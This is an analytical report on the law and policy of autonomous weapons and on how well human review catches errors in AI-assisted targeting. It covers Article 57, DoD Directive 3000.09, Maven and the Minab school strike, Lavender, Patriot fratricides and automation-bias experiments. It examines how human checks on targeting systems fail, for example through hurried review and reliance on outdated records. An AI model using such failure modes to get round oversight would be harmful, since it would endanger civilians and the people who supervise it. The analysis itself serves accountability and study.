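Schwarz and Dorsey, who interpret the law most strictly, argue in Asia Times that targeting requires context-specific judgements about the target, the likely harm to civilians and the available precautions, and that people cannot delegate these tasks to machines. In their view, an autonomous weapon takes over the targeting rather than just influencing human judgement. If they are right, sending a weapon to find its own targets is hard to reconcile with Article 57.

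The positions Türkiye and the United States took in Geneva are much more permissive. They imply that a commander has already verified the targets by choosing a weapon that recognises only certain vehicles and confining it to a particular area and period.

The ICRC's position is closer to the middle than its campaign for a treaty might suggest. It holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks in the process. But an autonomous weapon by definition selects its target after activation, so a human has to make that judgment earlier. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. At that point, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable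 changes.

This accepts verification in advance in principle. In practice it rules out many missions, because nobody can assess every possible strike by a weapon that roams a city for a day. The ICRC thinks such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time. It also rejects classifying objects as military in advance, except to some extent for those that are military by nature.

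Neither the ICRC nor the two governments claim that a human must look at every target. Their main legal disagreement is about how tightly a commander must confine the weapon. They also disagree over whether the commander must separately conclude that its use will be lawful.

The answer depends partly on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander expects a drone to destroy ten vehicles during a flight, nine in open country and one beside a clinic. If the whole flight is a single attack, the commander can weigh the military value of destroying all ten against the harm at the clinic. If each strike is a separate attack, the one beside the clinic may be unlawful however useful the other nine are. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which the ICRC cites along with statements by several other countries, holds that states should assess an attack's military advantage as a whole. The ICRC agrees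 where the strikes serve one composite objective, such as disabling an air-defence system, but otherwise wants each strike assessed separately.

Anti-vehicle mines are strong evidence against the strictest reading of Article 57, which is that the duty to verify means a human must always see the target just before the strike. The ICRC describes these mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and nobody looks at the vehicle that sets one off. Yet states have regulated them without banning them. If the strictest reading were right, the mines would be unlawful and the Convention's protocol on mines would make little sense.

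The same history weakens the argument that general law is enough. The parties adopted rules on mines in 1980 and soon judged them insufficient. In 1996 they added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active, and in 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines. The general duty to take precautions was already in force throughout this period. Governments evidently found that commanders needed more specific instructions than to do "everything feasible".

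### A human check as a feasible precaution

Article 57 could require a human to look at the target in one case, when the attacker could feasibly use a weapon that allows it. According to the ICRC, an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying the chosen weapon made it impossible, and must also consider what would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a commander has one drone with a video link and another without, and the first could carry out the attack, the law may require the commander to use the first and have someone look at the target.

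The ICRC adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend continues during the attack. It wants designers to build autonomous weapons so that a user can monitor them and intervene in time. Where that is impossible, the weapon should destroy or neutralise itself once it no longer serves its purpose.

On this interpretation, existing law requires a human check whenever a person could practicably look and stop the attack. But feasibility includes military considerations, so commanders have a lot of room to argue that a check was impracticable because of jamming, a lack of operators, or the risk that the target would escape. An outsider who disagrees will usually do so months later and without the commander's information.

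The ICRC thinks existing law leaves some questions open. It says states disagree about which limits follow from that law, and it wants a treaty partly to settle the disagreement.

It seems most likely that the negotiators removed the human assessment of legal obligations. In that case, the claim that the deletion changed little holds only if the law already requires such an assessment. The ICRC says that it does. The United States denied this in Geneva, so it cannot easily defend the deletion by saying that the law already requires the assessment.

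### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States has no treaty duty under Article 57, but it has a published policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive, which replaced a 2012 version, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

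The directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgement, and the phrase does not require an operator to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it sets out how the Pentagon may approve one. A commander's decision about where, when and against what to launch could therefore be an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks and noted that it did not radically change the earlier policy.

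The text often mentions verification, but this means the Pentagon checking the weapon before it enters service, not checking each target. Engineers must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. Senior officials must then verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

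According to 谭's summary of the Post's report, several provisions of the directive resemble the deleted UN wording, including one that relies on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The summary seems to merge two neighbouring provisions, one on human judgement and the other on testing. If the Post's reporters had seen the deleted UN sentence and thought it similar to either provision, it was probably a general duty to use human judgement rather than a rule about approving each target.

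The directive more closely matches the other deleted provisions. It requires testing to provide confidence that weapons will function as anticipated, and technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It covers design and development as well as use, and it incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including that systems must be traceable and reliable. US forces were therefore already subject to versions of several conditions that US diplomats reportedly helped to remove in Geneva, though a government can want a rule for its own forces without wanting other states to hold it to that rule.

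Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. The second exemption is similar to the one for air defence that could have answered Singapore's objection in Geneva.

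The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The rule on human judgement would still apply, but senior officials would not have to check whether the weapon complies with it. Outsiders also know little about how the review works in practice. Breaking Defense reported that when campaigners asked the Pentagon in January 2023 about past use of the review, it said it could not comment on specific weapons.

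One provision requires the weapon, once in action, to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator. A drone must therefore stop or get operator input before leaving its assigned area, but this provision does not require it to do either before attacking a matching target inside that area.

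Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than this. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. The official may have meant only that a human decides to launch the weapon and is responsible for its use.

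### The revision due on 3 September

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (March 2026) warned that the Pentagon's January AI memo had apparently removed the requirement of appropriate human judgement. The memo prioritised rapid adoption, but the directive seems to have remained in force. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June still cited the directive as current policy, and President Trump ordered an update of it that month, which would have made little sense if its main rule had already been removed.

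The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to issue the update and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day the chair in Geneva presented his revised draft, so the US delegation was negotiating international wording on human judgement when its own government was due to rewrite the domestic version.

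The new directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which requires agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Commanders remain accountable for the use of AI. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving its targets. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for neglecting "appropriate human oversight", but it does not require the Pentagon to keep the phrase about human judgement.

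谭 reports that the government had still not published a new version in late September. Vincent's 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for its drone forces, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), does not mention one. The department may have finished a revision without releasing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. The January 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide, but it may not match the rules now in force. Those rules will soon govern many more weapons, because the planned command is meant to build up cheap unmanned systems quickly and begin operating by October 2027.

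Outside experts disagree about what the revision should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not clearly cover a program that only draws up target lists. The CSIS proposal could bring such programs under the rule on human judgement. Tan (2026) proposes updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

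In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons into hitting civilians or friendly forces. A person looking at the target might notice the deception, but a commander who approved a target profile hours earlier would have no chance to notice it.

Congress could also put the rule into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The directive requires designers to make human judgement possible, while the bill would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise it. The bill would also require a way for operators to intervene and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. These records would restore for US forces some of the traceability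 that the Geneva text lost. According to NOTUS, the bill would extend the standard of human judgement to the use of AI in planning attacks, which the Geneva text leaves out.

Even so, the committee kept the undefined phrase "appropriate levels". The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's wording would get through Congress. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thought that a law on the human role in decisions to use force would make a difference.

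A law would last longer than a directive, which the Pentagon can change without approval from outside the executive branch. A company's terms of use are even less secure. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. Under the June memorandum, agencies must also make sure that no supplier can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend.

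### Britain, NATO and Russia

Other Western policies use similarly flexible wording. The British defence ministry's rules of November 2024 call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A British commander could comply with either policy by approving each target or, in a suitable setting, by supervising a weapon that selects its own targets.

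The wording is vague because the same ministry has to write rules for a ship's missile defences and for a drone over a town, and one fixed procedure would suit at most one of them. But a flexible rule lets the armed force decide what each situation requires, and a commander under pressure will probably not choose the slowest acceptable procedure.

Russia's clearest public commitment is its treaty duty under Article 57. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control, which leaves outsiders no common standard for judging whatever rules Russian forces follow. The United States, the other government that reportedly removed the human check, has a detailed public policy but not the treaty duty.

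### A truck that nobody has seen

Suppose an army launches an autonomous drone to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. The commander has entered the truck model, an area near the front and a two-hour period. The drone finds a matching truck that no operator has seen.

Under Article 57, the answer depends mostly on what the commander knew before launch. The ICRC warns about almost the same case, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. If ten such trucks are in the area, eight carrying soldiers and two carrying families, software that recognises the model perfectly but picks trucks at random still has a one-in-five chance of attacking a family with each strike. The ICRC would regard the launch as an indiscriminate attack if the commander could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to trigger a strike.

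The commander could avoid this by choosing a stretch of front that civilians have left, or by limiting the drone to armoured troop carriers, which civilians rarely drive. If reconnaissance shows that only soldiers are using the road, the launch may be lawful under both the ICRC's interpretation and the more permissive one, even if no one looks at the truck. The two interpretations diverge as civilians return, because Türkiye mainly asks whether a human authorised the parameters, while the ICRC would also ask whether those parameters still excluded civilians an hour later.

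With a working video link, someone could look at the truck, and if waiting a minute would do little harm, looking is a feasible precaution. If the army had a suitable drone with a link but sent one without, the commander would need a good reason. If the enemy is jamming every link, nobody can look, but the commander still may not launch into mixed civilian and military traffic and rely on luck to avoid hitting civilians.

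The duty to cancel an attack offers little protection once the drone is on its own. The attacker must stop if it becomes apparent that the truck is civilian, but nobody is watching to notice. An army could therefore leave this duty with almost no effect by choosing a weapon that sends no information back, which is why the ICRC's argument about the choice of weapon is important.

Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is autonomous because its operator has selected a type of target, a model of truck, and not a particular truck. Senior Pentagon officials would have to review it before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver. The exemption for defending bases and ships would not apply. A trained commander could then launch the drone with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive does not require an operator to approve the strike when the drone finds the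 truck within its set area and two-hour limit.

If a scout had reported a particular convoy of three trucks and an operator had selected it, the drone could be classified as semi-autonomous and would then not need the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon intended to attack only "specific target groups" is semi-autonomous, and a discrete formation counts as such a group, much as it did for the chair in Geneva. A human would have chosen the convoy, but perhaps nobody would notice that a family's truck had joined it before the drone arrived.

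The deleted UN provision's effect on this case would have depended on what it required. A duty to assess legality would have made someone consider, probably before launch, whether families might be driving the same trucks. An army that accepts the ICRC's interpretation of existing law already accepts that duty. The provision would have mattered more for the United States, which does not accept that interpretation, although its own directive requires commanders to follow the law of war. A duty to approve each target would have required more of every army, because an operator would have had to see the truck before the drone could strike it.

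## Whether a human check prevents mistaken strikes

Campaigners who forecast more civilian deaths assume that a person checking a target before a strike will often notice if it is wrong. Most documented cases that test this assumption involve decision-support systems, which leave the decision to strike to people. These cases are therefore better evidence of how well people review a machine's work than of what happens when nobody does.

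### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes ways to carry out the attack, according to a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

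Reports disagree about how much Anthropic's Claude contributed. The Decoder writes that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, much as the Post reported. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, which scans and summarises documents, while Maven itself can suggest targets and help rank them. These accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a building can end up on a list because of a chatbot's summary of intelligence reports, even if nobody asked the chatbot to pick targets.

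It is also unclear how long people spent on each target. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. Both accounts can be right, because a target can wait in a queue for two days and then be reviewed for only half a minute.

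The reporting on the war does not give the share of Maven's suggestions that reviewers refused, which would be the most useful number. A high share would suggest that reviewers were really checking, while a share near zero could mean either that they approved whatever they saw or that the suggestions were good.

According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may do much better. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time, which means they misjudged about one object in six, and bad weather makes their job harder too.

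Palantir's software can also reduce the human role in an attack to very little. Tamara Rozouvan of the defence publisher Janes, who spoke to company representatives for *Special Report*, understands that users can automate parts of the platform until a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet. This arrangement has no analysts further along who might notice a mistake, so catching one depends heavily on what the soldier can see on a small screen.

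### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at about 10:45 local time, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports included death tolls of 168 (UN News, 2026) and 175 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Researchers at Airwars, which documents civilian harm, later identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). A UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers and attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

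The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and US records still classified the site as military. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports from September, gives the fullest account of why the mistake lasted so long. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The people choosing targets seven years later apparently never saw the note.

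Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI, according to the same reports. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, those staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

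In March, before these findings leaked, Albergotti's sources disputed the emphasis on AI and blamed the people who had compiled target lists over decades. The compound was a fixed site that planners would have selected in advance, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because searching the internet or comparing old and new images could have revealed the school.

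The two accounts agree that an old record was wrong and that nobody corrected it, but they differ on whether Maven made the error less likely to be caught. EconoTimes, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, writes that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed officials, but its sources were involved in the internal review, whereas Albergotti's were mostly explaining how targeting normally works. It is more plausible that people created the error and that misplaced trust in the software removed one chance to find it.

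The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation. Lawmakers said the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November, O'Connor writes.

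A person very probably approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he was not reporting a finding. If he is right, the United States hit a school even though it had complied with the most literal version of the deleted requirement.

This can happen with a fixed site, for example. A reviewer opens the file, which gives the coordinates and the label "IRGC facility". The image shows buildings at those coordinates, next to a base. Everything matches because the label and the recommendation come from the same old record. The reviewer has confirmed that the target is the one on the list, but hasn't checked whether it belongs on the list. Albergotti similarly writes that the images gave reviewers little reason for doubt unless they compared them with older ones.

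Minab is also evidence that people can catch such errors. The analyst caught this one in 2019 with ordinary satellite images and enough time to look at them. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list, so the information would probably have prevented the strike if it had reached the right database.

Specialists in civilian harm might also have noticed the mistake in 2026, but Bloomberg reported that they did not assess the site before the strike. It linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their role. Nobody can know whether they would have examined this one site among a thousand, though checking what a building is used for was much closer to their job than to the job of an officer working through a list.

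American forces made comparable mistakes before they had Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and one in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The second strike is evidence against lack of time being the main problem, because US forces had followed the car from the air for about eight hours, as the head of Central Command acknowledged afterwards. They believed from the start that the driver was working for a terrorist group, and they interpreted what they saw accordingly.

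### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

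The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law.

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the 20-second figure, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation to argue that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under its rules of engagement. They don't discuss the evidence or establish how long reviews took. The 20-second figure is best treated as a serious allegation by insiders, which the military and some outside researchers dispute.

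If the allegation is true, the reviewers checked whether each target was a man, when they needed to check whether Lavender had correctly identified him as a member of Hamas. Their check would catch cases where the software had picked a woman, but not cases where it had picked a man who did not belong to Hamas. Spending another minute on the same check would have helped very little.

If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, a requirement for human review would have changed even less. A commander who accepts a 90 per cent chance of being right may review a target carefully, find nothing to contradict the rating, and approve it. About one in ten of those approvals would still be wrong because of the threshold, even though the reviewer followed the rules.

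According to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff obtained the 10 per cent figure by checking several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand. So slower human review did find errors, at least in a sample. The army then used the result to decide that the system was accurate enough for general use.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Both kinds of failure occurred before modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

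The British inquiry into the first incident found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was apparently not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. According to the inquiry, they had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. The inquiry also said that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

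A check could have worked here even if the operator had no special insight, because a short delay would have given the machine time to correct itself. But a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery during the delay. The incident therefore supports the argument for acting quickly as much as the argument for review, and it is a reason to give crews better information before the minute begins. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2005. It criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended more operator involvement and control.

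### Cadets, civilians and a wrong answer from the computer

Accident reports leave out the bad strikes that a reviewer stopped, because no accident occurred. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes and how often they miss them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University published one in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

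In May 2025 the same two researchers and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each participant used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants completed five practice rounds without time pressure, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

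Participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training. They measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail for participants to check the advice themselves.

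Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds where the advice was correct, so nobody could make this mistake. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets made the mistake 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

The cadets did not catch all of the other 92 per cent of the errors, because some had the wrong answer from the start. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to the wrong one. If each group's first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets given wrong advice would therefore have ended up with the right answer about 69 times out of 100, and civilians about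 34 times.

This estimate is rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and used clearer pictures, but it suggests that about 23 of the cadets' 31 failures came from not recognising the aircraft and only eight from deferring to the computer. For people with that much training, a better picture or more practice might prevent more mistakes than a warning about automation bias.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was described as still in training (4.6 per cent). Whether the advice came from a machine or a human made no significant difference. A human analyst's mistaken label may therefore be as hard for a reviewer to reject as a machine's, which fits what happened at Minab.

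Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups disregarded correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it apparently includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Otherwise, people would have rejected about nine out of ten correct recommendations, since only about half of the advice was correct.

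Real reviewers would probably do worse than these cadets. The cadets committed to their own answer before seeing the machine's, which gave them a reason to stick to it, whereas an officer reviewing a target list sees the machine's answer first. The cadets were also not tired or under fire, and they had the identification guide in front of them. The experiment tested only whether people follow bad advice. The alleged failure at Minab was the other form of automation bias, in which people do nothing because the system gives no warning. The researchers say their design could not measure that form.

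The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and included a much larger share of women. The researchers, one of whom works at West Point, think the academy's training helped but accept they cannot prove it.

In experiments published in Scientific Reports in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave participants a harder task. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one image again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

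Different access to information probably explains much of the gap. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against, so they had little reason to prefer their own guess. The cadets could look at the wing again, and people who can check advice tend to resist it when it is bad.

More accurate software may make the reviewer's job harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 literature review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with systems that are consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row will find it hard to consider that the next one might be a school.

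### Reviewing 1,000 targets

A calculation with illustrative figures helps to show how much the quality of review matters. Software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and the force attacks every target that its reviewers do not reject. In the table, careful reviewers spend 10 minutes on each target and catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones, while hurried reviewers spend 20 seconds and catch 10 per cent.

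| Review | Wrong targets caught | Mistaken strikes left | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Hurried, 20 seconds a target | 10 | 90 | 5.6 |
| Careful, 10 minutes a target | 80 | 20 | 167 |

The hurried review leaves nine-tenths of the mistakes uncorrected, even though it looks like a safeguard. The careful review takes 30 times as long and prevents 70 more mistaken strikes. This takes about 2.3 hours of work for each additional strike prevented.

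Reviewing each target for 10 minutes would not be much work for an armed force. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would take seven reviewers on duty at all times, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. At the average pace of the first month in Iran (13,000 targets), nine full-time reviewers would be enough. A second opinion on every target would double these numbers, but they would still be small for a campaign of this size.

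A shortage of staff therefore does little to justify hurried review of buildings that planners have had on a list for years. It is a stronger reason to hurry when the target is moving and may be gone in 10 minutes, or when the unit is small. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Twenty people on 12-hour shifts work a total of 240 hours a day, and careful review of 1,000 targets would take more than two-thirds of that time.

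The calculation is too optimistic because it treats all errors as equally easy to catch. Suppose half of the 100 wrong targets come from outdated records that the reviewers also rely on. Careful reviewers would catch none of those 50 and 80 per cent of the other 50, which leaves 60 mistaken strikes instead of 20. Giving reviewers 20 minutes for each target wouldn't help them catch the errors from outdated records, but a current satellite image might.

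It also assumes that the software and the reviewers' performance both stay the same. If better software cut the wrong targets from 100 to 20, and the reviewers then relaxed and caught only 10 per cent, 18 mistaken strikes would remain, almost the same number as with careful review of the worse software. An army could pay for a much better system and save working hours while hardly reducing the harm to civilians.

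### What reviewers need in order to catch errors

More time helps when the reviewer has a way of learning something new. It would probably have saved the Tornado, and the analyst who spotted the changes at Minab had no launch schedule to meet. But eight hours did not prevent the deaths of the driver and the children in Kabul.

Independent information seems to matter more. The reviewer needs a source that does not repeat the machine's mistake, such as a recent image, a list of schools or a colleague who knows the town. Albergotti mentions that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Similarly, research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that the best designs for reducing automation bias make users verify an output for themselves. Simplistic or very demanding explanations from the machine can increase misplaced trust. One easy measure would be to have reviewers record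 what they think a building is before they see the software's label, as the cadets did with the aircraft.

For autonomous weapons, this modestly supports human approval of each target, because live drone video shows the street as it is now and an old database cannot. For a fixed site like the one at Minab, a legal assessment before launch would have been the better safeguard, because the important facts had been available for years and the assessor would have had time to look for them.

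There is less evidence about the authority to refuse. Reviewers of American target lists evidently have it in principle, since experts expect them to remove a school once they know about it, but they may feel pressure to keep up. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, warned Albergotti that relying on machine outputs could short-circuit critical human review. No cadet in the experiment had a commander waiting for an answer, so the results don't show how often a junior officer would refuse.

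Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies what the military already does. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. A force that does not examine what it hit cannot know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

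The Pentagon has been losing some of its ability to do this. Its civilian protection centre lost most of its employees and gave up a database of records. In the same period the centre was building an AI assistant that was supposed to make its assessments faster, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).
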